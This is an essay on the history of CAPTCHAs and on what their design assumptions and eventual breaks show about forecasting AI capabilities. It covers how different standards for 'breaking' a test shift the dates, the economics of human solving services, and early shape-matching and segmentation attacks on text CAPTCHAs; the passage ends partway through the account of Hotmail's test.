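# What the history of CAPTCHAs shows about forecasting AI capabilities

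## What a CAPTCHA is and why each one contains a forecast

A CAPTCHA is a test that a computer generates and grades, which most people pass and current programs fail. In the best-known kind, a visitor to a registration page types out warped letters shown in a picture. The name comes from the phrase "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", which alludes to a test the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a human judge, rather than a computer, questions a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which.

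Websites use CAPTCHAs to keep out bots, programs that pose as visitors to open accounts, post advertisements or stuff ballots. A site that relies on a CAPTCHA assumes that programs cannot do the task well enough to get through. This is the test's hardness assumption. It has to hold for as long as the test is in use, so whoever deploys a CAPTCHA is in effect forecasting that a particular AI capability will not arrive soon. The early designers seldom said when they expected that capability to arrive.

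### The abuse that the first tests answered

In 1997, the search engine AltaVista let anyone submit web pages to its index through a free service called Add-URL. *Human Interactive Proofs and Document Image Analysis* (Baird and Popat, 2002) recounts that some users automated their submissions, sending in large numbers of addresses to skew the rankings. Andrei Broder, AltaVista's chief scientist, and his colleagues began requiring users to read a picture of random letters, each tilted, resized and set in its own typeface. People could read the letters, but optical character recognition (OCR) software, which converts pictures of text into text, could not. Broder said that spam submissions fell by over 95 percent.

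The AltaVista team described the procedure in a patent they applied for in April 1998, *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems* (Lillibridge, Abadi and colleagues, 2001). The server draws a random string of characters, distorts it and lays it over a confusing background such as a maze. It sends the visitor this picture along with a hash, a code computed from the right answer and a secret key. Nobody can feasibly recover the answer from the hash. The visitor types a guess, and the server computes a hash from it in the same way. If the two hashes match and time has not run out, the server grants the request. Grading is easy because the server made the picture from the answer and never has to read the picture.

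Lillibridge and colleagues thought that a string of eight characters and a limit of five minutes were sufficient "at this time". Part of that judgement is arithmetic, because eight letters and digits make about 2.8 trillion possible strings, far too many for blind guessing to work. The rest is a forecast, because no similar calculation could show how many years would pass before software could read the picture.

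Yahoo had a broader problem, which its chief scientist, Udi Manber, described to computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh in September 2000. Robinson (2002) reports in *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?* that companies were sending bots into Yahoo's chat rooms to market products and gather personal information, while spammers' programs signed up for free email accounts by the hundred. In a *Cover Letter* to a journal's editors, von Ahn, Blum and Langford repeated a rumour that one bot was obtaining 400,000 accounts a day from Microsoft's MSN.

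Manuel Blum, a cryptographer at CMU, and his doctoral student Luis von Ahn led the group that answered Manber. They coined the word CAPTCHA and built several tests. Gimpy showed seven distorted, overlapping words from an 850-word dictionary and asked for any three of them. Manber feared Gimpy would drive away customers, so Yahoo used a simpler version, EZ-Gimpy, with one distorted word on a noisy background. KDnuggets' *Bot administers automated Turing Test* (2001) dates EZ-Gimpy's introduction to September 2001.

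### The definitions of 2003

The general idea was older than either system. In *Verification of a human in the loop*, an unpublished manuscript from 1996 or 1997, Naor proposed challenging visitors to a web service with problems that people find easy and that the best known programs fail a fair part of the time. The first formal definition appeared in *CAPTCHA* (2003), a paper for cryptographers by von Ahn, Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford.

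In plain words, they ask for two things. Most people must pass the test nearly every time. And any program that passes it often must give its owner the means to solve an AI problem that experts regard as unsolved. In symbols, the definition goes up in steps:

- The success of a person or program over a test V is the probability that V accepts its answers. V is (α, β)-human executable if at least a share α of people have success greater than β. A test that nine people in ten pass more than 95 percent of the time is (0.9, 0.95)-human executable, and only an experiment on people can establish this.
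- An AI problem is a triple (S, D, f): a set S of instances, a probability distribution D over them, and a function f that gives the right answers. For EZ-Gimpy, S holds the possible pictures, D describes how often the generator produces each one, and f maps a picture to its word.
- A program A is a (δ, τ) solution if it takes at most time τ on any instance and answers correctly with probability at least δ, that is, Pr[A(x) = f(x)] ≥ δ for x drawn from D. The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program is a (δ, τ) solution and the AI community agrees that one is hard to find.
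- V is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it is (α, β)-human executable and there is a (δ, τ)-hard AI problem that anyone could solve with the help of a program whose success over V exceeds η.

The last step borrows the idea of a reduction from cryptography, a proof that breaking one thing would mean solving another. For word-reading tests the reduction is almost trivial, since the test is the AI problem itself. It is more informative for a test the group called MATCHA, in which the user sees an image beside a distorted image and must decide whether the second comes from the first. Von Ahn and colleagues prove that a program with success η over MATCHA yields a program that identifies distorted images with probability at least η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)), where N is the number of images in the pool. The guarantee is loose. With 1,000 images and a program that passes 99 percent of the time, it comes to just under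 5 percent, which is far better than chance but far from a solution to image recognition. A reduction of this kind links the difficulty of the test to the difficulty of the problem, but it doesn't show how long the problem will stay hard.

### Hard according to whom, and until when

Von Ahn and colleagues define a problem as hard if the people working on it agree that it is. They could not have proved that no program can pass the test, because they count the human brain as a program, and it passes. They argue that cryptographers already rely on this kind of agreement. The security of many codes rests on a shared belief that nobody can factor a number of 1,024 binary digits in reasonable time.

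Both halves of the definition, "no current program" and the agreement of experts, refer to the present without specifying a date. An unchanged test can therefore satisfy the definition one year and fail it the next, and the failure would not show that the original label was wrong. Von Ahn and colleagues declined to guess whether the wider families of image problems they hoped to use would last, because nobody had yet published precise versions as challenges and so there was no way to tell.

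According to Baird and Popat, one property that Blum, von Ahn and Langford wanted in 2000 was that the test should resist automatic attack for many years, even as technology advances and even if attackers know the algorithm. This is a vague forecast, and the formal definition of 2003 includes no such requirement. Baird and Popat also asked how long a test such as pessimal print, a scheme of Baird's that imitates bad printing, could withstand a serious attack. They gave reasons for optimism but didn't estimate a number of years.

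Part of the explanation may be that a CAPTCHA has to stay secure for less time than a code does. An encrypted letter may have to stay secret for decades, whereas a CAPTCHA only has to work until the visitor has answered. Von Ahn and colleagues point out that if a program learns the task, the site can switch to another, and earlier uses of the test are not compromised. A cryptographer who fears that 1,024 digits are too few can move to 2,048, but AI problems have no equivalent setting, although a site can ask for several correct answers in a row. The operator is therefore betting that the task will stay hard until a replacement is ready, which is a weaker claim than "many years" but still a forecast.

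The consensus rested on few people. Before Yahoo's test was broken, the CMU group had invited prominent AI researchers to examine its puzzles. One was Jitendra Malik, a computer vision specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, who told Robinson in the spring of 2002 that he could probably defeat EZ-Gimpy fairly easily. He said of full Gimpy, "I don't know how to solve it, yet". The test on Yahoo's registration page was therefore doubtful by the 2003 standard while it was in use, because a leading researcher in the field did not agree that the problem was hard.

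### The win-win argument

This did not trouble the designers much. Von Ahn and colleagues remark that many AI researchers expect every hard AI problem to be solved eventually, and Blum told Robinson much the same, citing chess as the precedent. The designers argued that either outcome would be good. If nobody breaks the test, websites can tell people from programs, and if somebody does, a useful AI problem has been solved. Hopper suggested that better vision programs could scan the whole Library of Congress, and that better sound recognition could improve hearing aids. Von Ahn and colleagues note that factoring lacks this second benefit, since fast factoring is useful mainly for breaking codes.

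The argument's first real case came within months, in September 2002, when Malik and his student Greg Mori wrote a program that solved more than 80 percent of EZ-Gimpy challenges using a general technique for recognising shapes. *Up to the Challenge* (Robinson, 2002) reports both sides' reactions. Blum was delighted, particularly because the technique was general. Manber found it nice with his academic hat on, "but with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done". The site that deployed the test benefits if it holds, but if a program breaks it, AI research gains and the site loses.

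The argument also leaves out some outcomes. An attacker may find a shortcut that works on only one test. Malik had warned that writing a program for a single puzzle would be wasted effort, since a small change to the puzzle would defeat it, and von Ahn and colleagues concede that they had no proof that a program that passes Yahoo's test can read text under other distortions. An attacker may also use no AI at all. Account abuse at Yahoo kept rising after the test was introduced, and Manber said that at least some of the companies responsible seemed to be employing people to fill in registrations for hours a day. When that happens, the site loses its protection and AI research gains nothing. The argument is sound for general solutions like Malik and Mori's, but how many later breaks were of that kind has to be checked against the historical record.

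Von Ahn and colleagues said that a primary goal of their project was to challenge the AI community. A CAPTCHA used this way resembles a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Like CAPTCHAs, benchmarks become less useful as AI systems improve. A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so close to its maximum that researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

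### What a forecast needs

We can judge the designers' expectations only if they stated them precisely enough. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction, complained in a class published by Edge (2015) that pundits leave out the conditions, time frame and likelihood of their forecasts, so nobody can assess their accuracy. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts reaching ten or more years ahead and found that many were too imprecise to judge.

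A usable forecast of AI capabilities specifies four things: a capability (such as reading distorted words), a level of performance (such as a 50 percent pass rate), a date, and a resolution criterion (a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the event has happened). For example, "Before 2005, no published program will pass more than half of 1,000 fresh EZ-Gimpy challenges, as graded by the test's own software" would have qualified, but nobody in the CMU group seems to have written such a forecast.

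The closest thing to a complete forecast came much later. In 2012 von Ahn, who had by then left the CAPTCHA business, told a newspaper that people could probably beat the machines for another ten years (Burling, 2012, *CAPTCHA*). Unlike the earlier statements, this one gave a time frame.

| Statement | Capability | Level | Date | Resolution criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltaVista patent, filed 1998 (Lillibridge and colleagues) | Reading a distorted string | Right answer within five minutes, no pass rate | "At this time" | None |
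| Design goals of 2000 (Baird and Popat) | Passing the test | Test rejects virtually all programs | "Many years" | None |
| Formal definition of 2003 (von Ahn and colleagues) | A precisely stated AI problem | Success above η, with η left open | None | A program exceeds η, once someone sets η |
| Von Ahn in 2012 (Burling) | Reading distorted text | As good as people | About 2022 | None |

A typical CAPTCHA paper follows the pattern of 2003. It defines the capability more exactly than most predictions about AI do, because the designer has to write a program that generates the task, but it gives no date. Von Ahn's remark gives a date but is less exact about the capability. Its standard, "as good as people", had also become easier to meet, since he told Burling that 92 percent of people got a reCAPTCHA right, against 97 percent for the tests of 2000. Still, the 2022 date makes his remark testable,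 unlike his statement in PBS's *Luis von Ahn* (2009) that computers will one day be able to do everything human beings can do.

The designers expressed likelihood only with the word "probably". Without numerical probabilities, their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen, cannot be checked directly. The unspecified value of η is a more immediate problem. Besides the program that beat EZ-Gimpy, Malik and Mori wrote one for full Gimpy, the puzzle that Malik had not known how to solve that spring. It succeeded about 20 percent of the time, and whether that counts as a break under the 2003 definition depends on the value chosen for η.

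## What counts as breaking a CAPTCHA

Malik and Mori's program for full Gimpy failed more often than it succeeded, but it still broke the test by some standards in the literature. The standards differ mainly in the pass rate they require, which is the share of complete challenges a program answers correctly. The required rate ranges from 0.01 percent to the human pass rate. Because programs tend to improve over years, the choice of standard can change the date when a CAPTCHA counts as broken by a decade or more.

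### From one in 10,000 to parity with people

The strictest standard comes from Microsoft researchers Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, who wrote in *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (2005) that programs should succeed no more than once in 10,000 attempts, while people should pass about 90 percent of the time. They set the pass rate for people to spare visitors repeated attempts, and based the limit for programs on the cost of hiring people to pass the test instead. They estimated that a test at registration added at most 0.002 cents to the cost of each message sent from a free email account, and that a spam message was worth at least 0.0025 cents. On those numbers, a spammer who hired people already came out slightly ahead, so a designer could at most hope to keep programs from being cheaper than people.

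In *Captcha Robustness*, Yan and El Ahmad (2011) called this pair of figures a commonly accepted goal. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, called the limit for programs "too ambitious", because random guesses can succeed, and counted a scheme as broken once an attacker reaches 1 percent. EZ-Gimpy, the test on Yahoo's registration page, illustrates their objection. Chellapilla and colleagues point out that its dictionary held only about 561 words, so a program that picks a word at random passes about 0.18 percent of the time, or 18 times Microsoft's limit. EZ-Gimpy was therefore broken by Microsoft's limit on the day it went up, but by the 1 percent standard it lasted a year, until Mori and Malik broke it.

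A threshold of 1 percent is also easier to measure. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell asked for at least 1,000 fresh challenges, so that a program has to pass ten of them and one easy picture cannot decide the result. Ten passes at Microsoft's limit would take about 100,000 labelled challenges. Because attackers can skip the pictures they find hard, they apply the 1 percent to a program's precision, which is the share of its attempts that it gets right. They call the share of challenges it attempts its coverage. A program that recognises one picture in fifty and skips the rest passes only 2 percent of all challenges, but its precision is close to 100 percent.

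Other researchers have set higher thresholds. The developers of reCAPTCHA, which supplies tests to other websites, used 5 percent as a rule of thumb. In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested seven vision-language models, general-purpose AI models that take in images and text and answer in text. They called a type of challenge broken if the models' average pass rate on a single attempt exceeded 40 percent with both plain and improved instructions.

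Matching human performance is the strictest standard for breaking a CAPTCHA and also the hardest to define, because people's pass rates vary so much. *How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues, 2010) reports that eBay's users passed 98.5 percent of nearly 14 million challenges in one week. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, got 93 percent of eBay's pictures right. A program that passed 95 percent would therefore have done better than the workers but worse than the users. Across 13 kinds of picture test, three workers all gave the same answer only 71 percent of the time.

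The same result can count as breaking a CAPTCHA under one standard but not another. In *The End is Nigh* (2014), Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues ran one program against eight text schemes. It passed 5 percent of Yahoo's challenges, 22 to 39 percent for two versions of reCAPTCHA, Wikipedia's scheme and an older scheme from the Chinese search engine Baidu, and 51 to 55 percent for CNN, eBay and a newer Baidu scheme. If passing 1 percent of challenges counts as breaking a scheme, the program broke all eight. If the threshold is 40 percent, it broke only three. If the program has to match people, and people pass 90 percent, it broke none. Von Ahn's remark in 2012 that people could probably beat the machines for another ten years compares machines with people, so a 22 percent pass rate on reCAPTCHA two years later does not refute it.

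### Why a low pass rate can be enough

On average, a program with pass rate *p* needs 1/*p* attempts for each success. At 1 percent that is 100 attempts, so a computer that makes one attempt a second would open 864 accounts a day. A blog post by the security company Webroot, *Who needs automated bots solving CAPTCHAs*, repeats a researcher's estimate that 10,000 hijacked computers could manage ten successes a second against reCAPTCHA, or 864,000 new accounts a day. If each computer makes one attempt a second, that takes a pass rate of 0.1 percent. This is why Chellapilla and colleagues warned that a test that people pass 90 percent of the time and programs pass 1 percent of the time may still be too weak if failed attempts cost the attacker almost nothing.

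However, many forums block an internet address after five to seven failures, according to *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010). An alert operator can also detect a program from a change in the overall share of correct answers over several days. Wang and colleagues give the chance of at least one success within *k* attempts as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With six attempts per address, a program that passes 1 percent of the time gets through from about 6 percent of addresses, so its owner uses up about 17 addresses for each account. At Microsoft's limit, the owner would use up about 1,700. A program that passes 40 percent of the time gets through from 95 percent of addresses.

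The pass rate that counts as breaking a CAPTCHA depends on the site. A 1 percent pass rate is enough for an attacker who controls thousands of hijacked computers, but not for one with only a few IP addresses. We can't tell from a published pass rate whether the test still protects anything unless we also know the limits on retries.

### Tests with several parts

Most text CAPTCHAs require every character to be right. If a challenge has *n* characters and a program reads each one correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, its pass rate is *p*^*n*. For six characters, an accuracy of 50 percent per character gives a pass rate of about 1.6 percent, 80 percent gives 26 percent, and 95 percent gives 74 percent.

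Suppose a program initially reads 20 percent of characters correctly and gains five percentage points every year. Over the first five years, its pass rate on six-character challenges rises from 0.006 percent to 0.8 percent, and an observer who saw only the pass rate might conclude that the program was not improving. Between the tenth and fifteenth years, the pass rate rises from 12 percent to 74 percent, so the test seems to fail suddenly even though the program's accuracy per character improved at the same speed throughout. The table shows when this imaginary program would cross each threshold.

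| Standard | Pass rate | Average attempts per success | Accuracy needed per character | Years until crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's limit (Chellapilla and colleagues) | 0.01% | 10,000 | 22% | 0.3 |
| Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell | 1% | 100 | 46% | 5.3 |
| reCAPTCHA's developers | 5% | 20 | 61% | 8.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 40% | 2.5 | 86% | 13.2 |
| Parity, if people pass 90% | 90% | 1.1 | 98% | 15.7 |

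Two people could therefore agree on every measurement of this program and still date the break more than 15 years apart.

Chellapilla and colleagues split the task into segmentation, which means finding where one character ends and the next begins, and recognition, which means identifying each isolated character. They estimated the pass rate as the segmentation rate multiplied by the recognition rate raised to the number of characters. For the email service Mailblocks, whose test had seven characters, that gave 0.888 × 0.959⁷, or 66 percent. For Google's test, which averaged 6.5 characters, it gave 0.102 × 0.893^6.5, or about 5 percent. The program recognized Google's isolated characters nearly as well as Mailblocks', but it rarely managed to isolate them. If it had segmented Google's test as well as Mailblocks', with no change in recognition, its pass rate would have been about 43 percent.

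The formula also holds only if errors are independent, and they often aren't, because some pictures are harder than others. A program might read every character in half the pictures and 60 percent of the characters in the other half. Its average accuracy per character would be 80 percent, but it would pass 52 percent of six-character challenges rather than the 26 percent the formula gives. When errors cluster like this, the pass rate starts out higher than *p*^*n* and later rises less steeply.

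Errors on individual characters compound for people too. Someone who reads each character correctly 98 percent of the time passes 89 percent of six-character tests but only 78 percent of twelve-character ones. Doubling the length cuts the pass rate of a program with 80 percent accuracy per character from 26 percent to 7 percent, but customers also fail more often, which annoys them.

### Amplifying a gap by repetition

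Even if people are only slightly better than programs at a challenge, a designer can tell them apart more reliably by repeating the test and allowing a few mistakes. Von Ahn and colleagues called this gap amplification in their 2003 paper. The site gives each visitor *m* new challenges in a row and accepts only those who pass more than *k* of them. If people pass a single challenge with probability β, and the best program passes with a lower probability η, some choice of *m* and *k* lets in nearly all people and almost no programs.

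The difficulty is that holding both kinds of error below ε takes a number of challenges *m* that grows in proportion to ln(1/ε)/(β − η)². If the gap β − η halves, the site needs about four times as many challenges. The gap is squared because a visitor's average score over *m* challenges typically differs from its expected value by an amount proportional to 1/√*m*, and the site can tell people from programs only when that difference is small compared with the gap.

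Suppose people pass a challenge 95 percent of the time and programs pass 60 percent of the time. Requiring 12 correct answers out of 14 admits 97 percent of people and 4 percent of programs, and 14 is the smallest number of challenges that keeps both error rates under 5 percent. At ten seconds per challenge, this takes more than two minutes. If programs improve to 80 percent, the site needs 50 challenges with at least 45 correct, which takes over eight minutes. At 90 percent, it needs about 300 challenges, which take about 50 minutes. Nobody will spend that long opening an email account, so adding challenges stops being practical well before programs catch up with people.

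Once programs catch up, it stops working even in theory, because when β equals η, any rule admits programs as often as people. If programs do better than people, the site can't simply reject visitors who do too well, because a program can make mistakes on purpose.

Designers also can't always restore the gap between human and program pass rates by making each challenge harder. Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues squeezed the letters of six-letter strings together by up to seven pixels, then tested both their program and Mechanical Turk workers on the results. Squeezing hard enough to bring the program's pass rate close to zero also brought the workers' pass rate below 20 percent. In terms of the 2003 definition, no amount of squeezing gave both a high β and a low η.

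### The price of a human answer

Repeating the test does little to stop an attacker who pays people to take it. If one answer costs a tenth of a cent, 14 answers cost 1.4 cents, and the test works as designed when it lets the person in. Motoyama and colleagues studied the companies that sell such answers. A customer's program sends the picture to the company, a worker types in the solution, and the company sends it back.

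The researchers bought answers from eight of these services between September 2009 and February 2010. Listed prices ran from $1 to $20 per 1,000 answers, and customers did not have to pay for wrong ones. Seven of the eight services typically got 86 to 89 percent of answers right. The median response time across all services was 14 seconds, fast enough for most websites. Prices had been falling along with wages. Advertisements offered workers as much as $10 per 1,000 answers in 2007 but commonly 75 cents by 2010, as employers moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam.

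Cost is therefore a threshold separate from the pass rate. A test fails commercially when passing it costs less than the attacker gains by getting in. Motoyama and colleagues illustrate this with an estimate that advertising drugs by spam earned about $0.00001 per message. If 1,000 CAPTCHA answers cost $1, a new email account pays for itself after about 100 messages. The same test may fail to protect a large email provider but still protect a little-read blog, where a posted advertisement earns almost nothing.

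Programs also have to compete with these prices. If a program costs $10,000 to write and passes 30 percent of the time, its owner has to use it more than 65 million times before it becomes cheaper than human labour at 50 cents per 1,000 solved CAPTCHAs, even if running it is free. A site can usually change its test long before that. The operator of one solving service told the researchers that he had tried software, but new programs stopped working too quickly: "It is a big waste of time." XRumer, a program for posting forum spam, had solved CAPTCHAs with its own software but added support for paid human solvers in August 2009.

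In 2010, anyone with a few dollars could pay people to solve most text CAPTCHAs in bulk, although no program could read them all. Motoyama and colleagues concluded that CAPTCHAs had succeeded at telling people from computers but did not prevent large-scale automated access. The hardness assumption still largely held, so treating the low price of answers as evidence about computer vision would have been badly misleading. Human workers can also learn a new test quickly, and one service was selling answers to Microsoft's cat-and-dog photograph test within about five weeks of its deployment.

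Prices have changed little since then. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, reports that the service 2Captcha advertises answers to ordinary picture tests at $0.50 to $1.00 per 1,000, and to reCAPTCHA's second version, which often uses photographs, at $1.00 to $2.99. hCaptcha's *How much is Google’s bot detection really worth?* says that the average price for reCAPTCHA has stayed below $1 per 1,000 since 2016, but hCaptcha sells a competing test and has a reason to stress how cheap it is to get past Google's. Wang and colleagues give a higher range for human services, $5 to $20 per 1,000, but they take it from earlier measurements, so the advertised prices are a better guide to what an attacker pays now.

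General-purpose AI models have not always been cheaper than 2Captcha. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) lists two solvers built on them, one at $2.40 per 100 challenges and the other at $3 to $13. Even the lower figure, $24 per 1,000, is eight times 2Captcha's highest advertised price. Newer models have since replaced the ones both solvers used, so the comparison may be out of date. Specialised programs that run on an attacker's own computers avoid these fees.

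It has also become harder to tell from a solving service's price whether people or programs do the work. Trend Micro's *Abusing Web Services Using Automated CAPTCHA-Breaking Services and Residential Proxies* found in 2023 that solving services sent CAPTCHAs to people and did not use advanced machine learning. By 2026, according to Rijo, 2Captcha tried automated recognition first and used people as a fallback. A low price shows that a site has lost protection, but it is evidence about AI only if programs are solving the CAPTCHAs.

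### Three dates for each test

A single "date of the break" would mix up these different events, so it helps to keep three dates apart.

The first public break of a CAPTCHA is the first published demonstration that a program passes the test often enough to defeat its purpose. A pass rate of 1 percent is a workable minimum, provided that the actual rate is also reported, since 1 percent and 90 percent are very different evidence about AI. The date of the first public break is the one to compare with a forecast that programs will not manage the task. It may be later than the first real break, because spammers have no reason to publish a working program and researchers may not bother to attack an obscure test.

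Cheap routine solving begins when attackers can buy or produce answers in bulk for less than most of them gain, and can keep doing so when the site adjusts its test. It matters whether people or programs do the solving. Cheap routine solving can come before the first public break, as it did for tests that only paid workers could pass, or after it. The 2014 program by Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues broke all eight schemes by the 1 percent standard, but they noted that reproducing it cost more than hiring cheap manual labour.

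Retirement is the date the operator withdraws the test. It depends on other things besides AI, such as how many customers the test drives away and whether a replacement is ready. It also depends on what counts as the same test. In December 2009 a blog reported a program that could solve reCAPTCHA's distorted words, and Motoyama and colleagues measured its pass rate at 18 percent on the version then in use. By 24 January 2010 reCAPTCHA had switched to another version, and the program's author had not updated the program to read it. Google shut down the distorted-word product on 1 April 2018, according to Rijo. The version that was attacked was therefore retired within six weeks of the blog report, while the product lasted more than eight years after it.

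## Distorted text: forecasts and breaks, 1997 to 2018

For two decades, the designers of text CAPTCHAs relied in turn on three hardness assumptions. They first assumed that programs could not read badly degraded words, then that programs could not find where one character ended and the next began, and finally that programs would keep failing on words that OCR software had already failed to read. Researchers disproved all three. Some of the attacks advanced machine vision in general, as expected under the win-win argument, but others only exploited peculiarities of a single test.

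### Pessimal print and the slow progress of OCR

In September 2001, Allison Coates and Richard Fateman of the University of California, Berkeley, and Henry Baird of the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) proposed pessimal print, a CAPTCHA that imitated bad printing. "Pessimal" is the opposite of "optimal". The computer picks one of 70 common English words, sets it in a random typeface and damages the picture using a mathematical model of printing and scanning defects. Depending on the settings, the letters come out blurred or speckled, so thick that they merge, or so thin that they fall into pieces.

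The researchers gave 685 of these images to three commercial OCR programs, which read almost none of the words. Ten Berkeley graduate students helped check that people could read the words. Baird and Popat report that, over a range of settings in the experiment, the students could always read the word and the programs never could.

The journal version of *PessimalPrint* (Baird, Coates and Fateman, 2003) forecast that the test "will defy automated attack for many years". Unusually for the time, it gave a reason that others could examine, which was that OCR and other kinds of machine vision had improved slowly over many decades. Baird and Popat developed the argument further, arguing that few vision technologies, if any, had been accurate, fully automatic and versatile all at once. They thought versatility was probably the hardest of the three, and reading pessimal print required a lot of it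 because the damage varied so much from picture to picture. They also thought it premature to conclude that degraded text was a much weaker challenge than photographs of objects.

The test used only 70 words, so a program could ignore the picture, guess, and pass about 1.4 percent of the time. That rate is above the 1 percent at which many researchers consider a CAPTCHA broken, and more than 100 times Microsoft's limit, so the published version was never secure. The flaw doesn't refute the forecast about machine reading, because a longer word list would have fixed it.

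After pessimal print, Baird designed BaffleText with Monica Chew, a Berkeley graduate student. It hides parts of a made-up word behind random circles, squares and ellipses. The words are pronounceable, such as "quasis" and "emperly", but a program cannot look them up in a dictionary. Pessimal print itself seems to have remained a research prototype, and nobody seems to have published an attack on it, so the forecast of 2001 never had a direct test. The closest substitute is what happened to Yahoo's EZ-Gimpy, which also consisted of a single damaged English word.

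### How Mori and Malik matched shapes

Baird and Chew were among the first to attack EZ-Gimpy, the CAPTCHA Yahoo used. According to Robinson, they modified an OCR program until it passed about 20 percent of Yahoo's challenges. The program always gave the same answer to the same picture, so Yahoo could have stopped it by leaving out the pictures the program could read.

Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik's break in September 2002 was more thorough. By the time they presented the work at a computer vision conference in June 2003, their pass rates had risen from over 80 percent to 92 percent for EZ-Gimpy and from about 20 percent to 33 percent for full Gimpy. The first public break of EZ-Gimpy came about a year after Baird and his colleagues made their forecast, and before the journal version was in print.

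In *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, Mori and Malik describe a shape by the relative positions of its parts. Their program places points along the edges in a picture. For each point, it records roughly how many other points lie in each direction and at each distance, with fine divisions nearby and coarser ones farther away. They call this record a shape context. Because the record is only approximate, a bent or stretched letter A has nearly the same shape contexts as a clean one.

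To read an EZ-Gimpy picture, the program goes through several rounds of elimination:

1. It compares 30 to 50 points in the picture with about 2,600 stored shape contexts, taken from clean images of the 26 letters. Each match counts as a vote for a certain letter at a certain position. This typically leaves between 5 and 30 candidate letters.
2. It links candidates that could stand next to each other, then discards every string that is not in EZ-Gimpy's dictionary of 561 words. To do this quickly, it checks runs of three letters. "Profit" stays in contention only if "pro", "rof", "ofi" and "fit" all occur among the candidates.
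3. For the one to ten words that remain, it bends clean templates of the letters to fit the picture and chooses the word with the best fit.

This program read 158 of 191 test pictures, or 83 percent. A second program, which matched whole words instead of letters, read 176 of the same 191, or 92 percent. It was slower, but it could also attempt full Gimpy, in which the words overlap so heavily that even a person can hardly make out a letter in isolation. For full Gimpy, it used the first or last two letters of a word to shortlist candidates from a dictionary of 411 words. It then erased the edges that its guess accounted for and tried to read the word underneath.

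Mori and Malik tested the second program on only 24 full Gimpy challenges, and it passed eight, or 33 percent. The true pass rate could plausibly be from 18 to 53 percent, so the rise from about 20 percent in 2002 may be partly due to chance. Either rate is far higher than a website's operators could accept.

Malik's explanation for the break also shows where Baird's reasoning went wrong. He told Robinson that OCR companies built their programs for ordinary variations in print and handwriting, and needed them to run far faster than a person reads. Text recognition could become much more powerful once a researcher dropped those constraints. Malik's first program took about a minute per picture. Baird and his colleagues had extrapolated mainly from the record of commercial OCR, which was a poor guide to what a motivated vision researcher could do in a few months. The attack came from research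 on recognising objects of all kinds. Malik then forecast that it would not be easy to create a text CAPTCHA that held up for long.

On their project page, *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, Mori and Malik argue that their method applies a general framework. The same basic ideas had been used to match handwritten digits, recognise three-dimensional objects and find people in images. They write that finding the letters T, A, M and E and connecting them into "tame" is like finding hands, feet, elbows and faces and connecting them into a person. Malik and another student, Serge Belongie, had developed shape contexts for object recognition before anyone applied them to Gimpy.

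The program that beat EZ-Gimpy relied on a short, known dictionary. Baird and Luk reported in *Protecting Websites with Reading-Based CAPTCHAs* (2003) that it failed against BaffleText. Mori and Malik also acknowledge that words on a flat page lack the shadows, lighting and third dimension that make up much of the difficulty of ordinary scenes. They had adapted a general technique to a narrow problem, and general object recognition remained unsolved.

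In 2004, two Microsoft researchers showed that an attacker didn't need the general technique. They passed 34 percent of EZ-Gimpy challenges without using the dictionary. They noticed that the letters were always black, however much the background changed, so simple image-cleaning rules could often pick them out.

### Microsoft's bet on segmentation

By then Microsoft had stopped relying on the difficulty of recognising letters. Simard, Szeliski and colleagues based the test at Hotmail, Microsoft's free email service, on the assumption that segmentation is much harder than recognition (*Using Character Recognition and Segmentation to Tell Computer from Humans*, 2003). They reported that the test had significantly reduced daily registrations and caused few problems for customer support.

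In 2004, Chellapilla and Simard tested this assumption on other companies' CAPTCHAs, including EZ-Gimpy, in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*. For each CAPTCHA, they labelled 2,500 pictures by hand and wrote a separate program to locate the characters. They then trained a convolutional neural network to identify the characters. Such a network learns small visual patterns from examples and looks for each pattern at every position in an image.

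| Test | Challenges correctly segmented | Isolated characters recognised | Average length | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
| EZ-Gimpy | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.2 | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.9% |

Success rates for recognition ranged from 82 to 96 percent, while those for segmentation ranged from 10 to 95 percent and accounted for most of the difference between strong and weak tests. Segmentation also took most of the researchers' programming time. Yahoo introduced its second version in August 2004, and within a few months Chellapilla and Simard published a program that passed nearly half of that version's challenges.

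They argued that segmentation should be harder because a program that hasn't located the characters has to try to recognise them at many positions. Most positions contain only a fragment of a character or parts of two, and no training set can cover all the possible fragments. The program then has to choose which candidates are the real characters. If it finds 20 candidates in an eight-character challenge, a random choice of eight will be right about once in 125,970 tries.

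Hotmail's test consisted of eight bent capital letters and digits, with random arcs scattered among them. Some arcs were as thick as the strokes of a letter, so that a program searching for characters would find too many.

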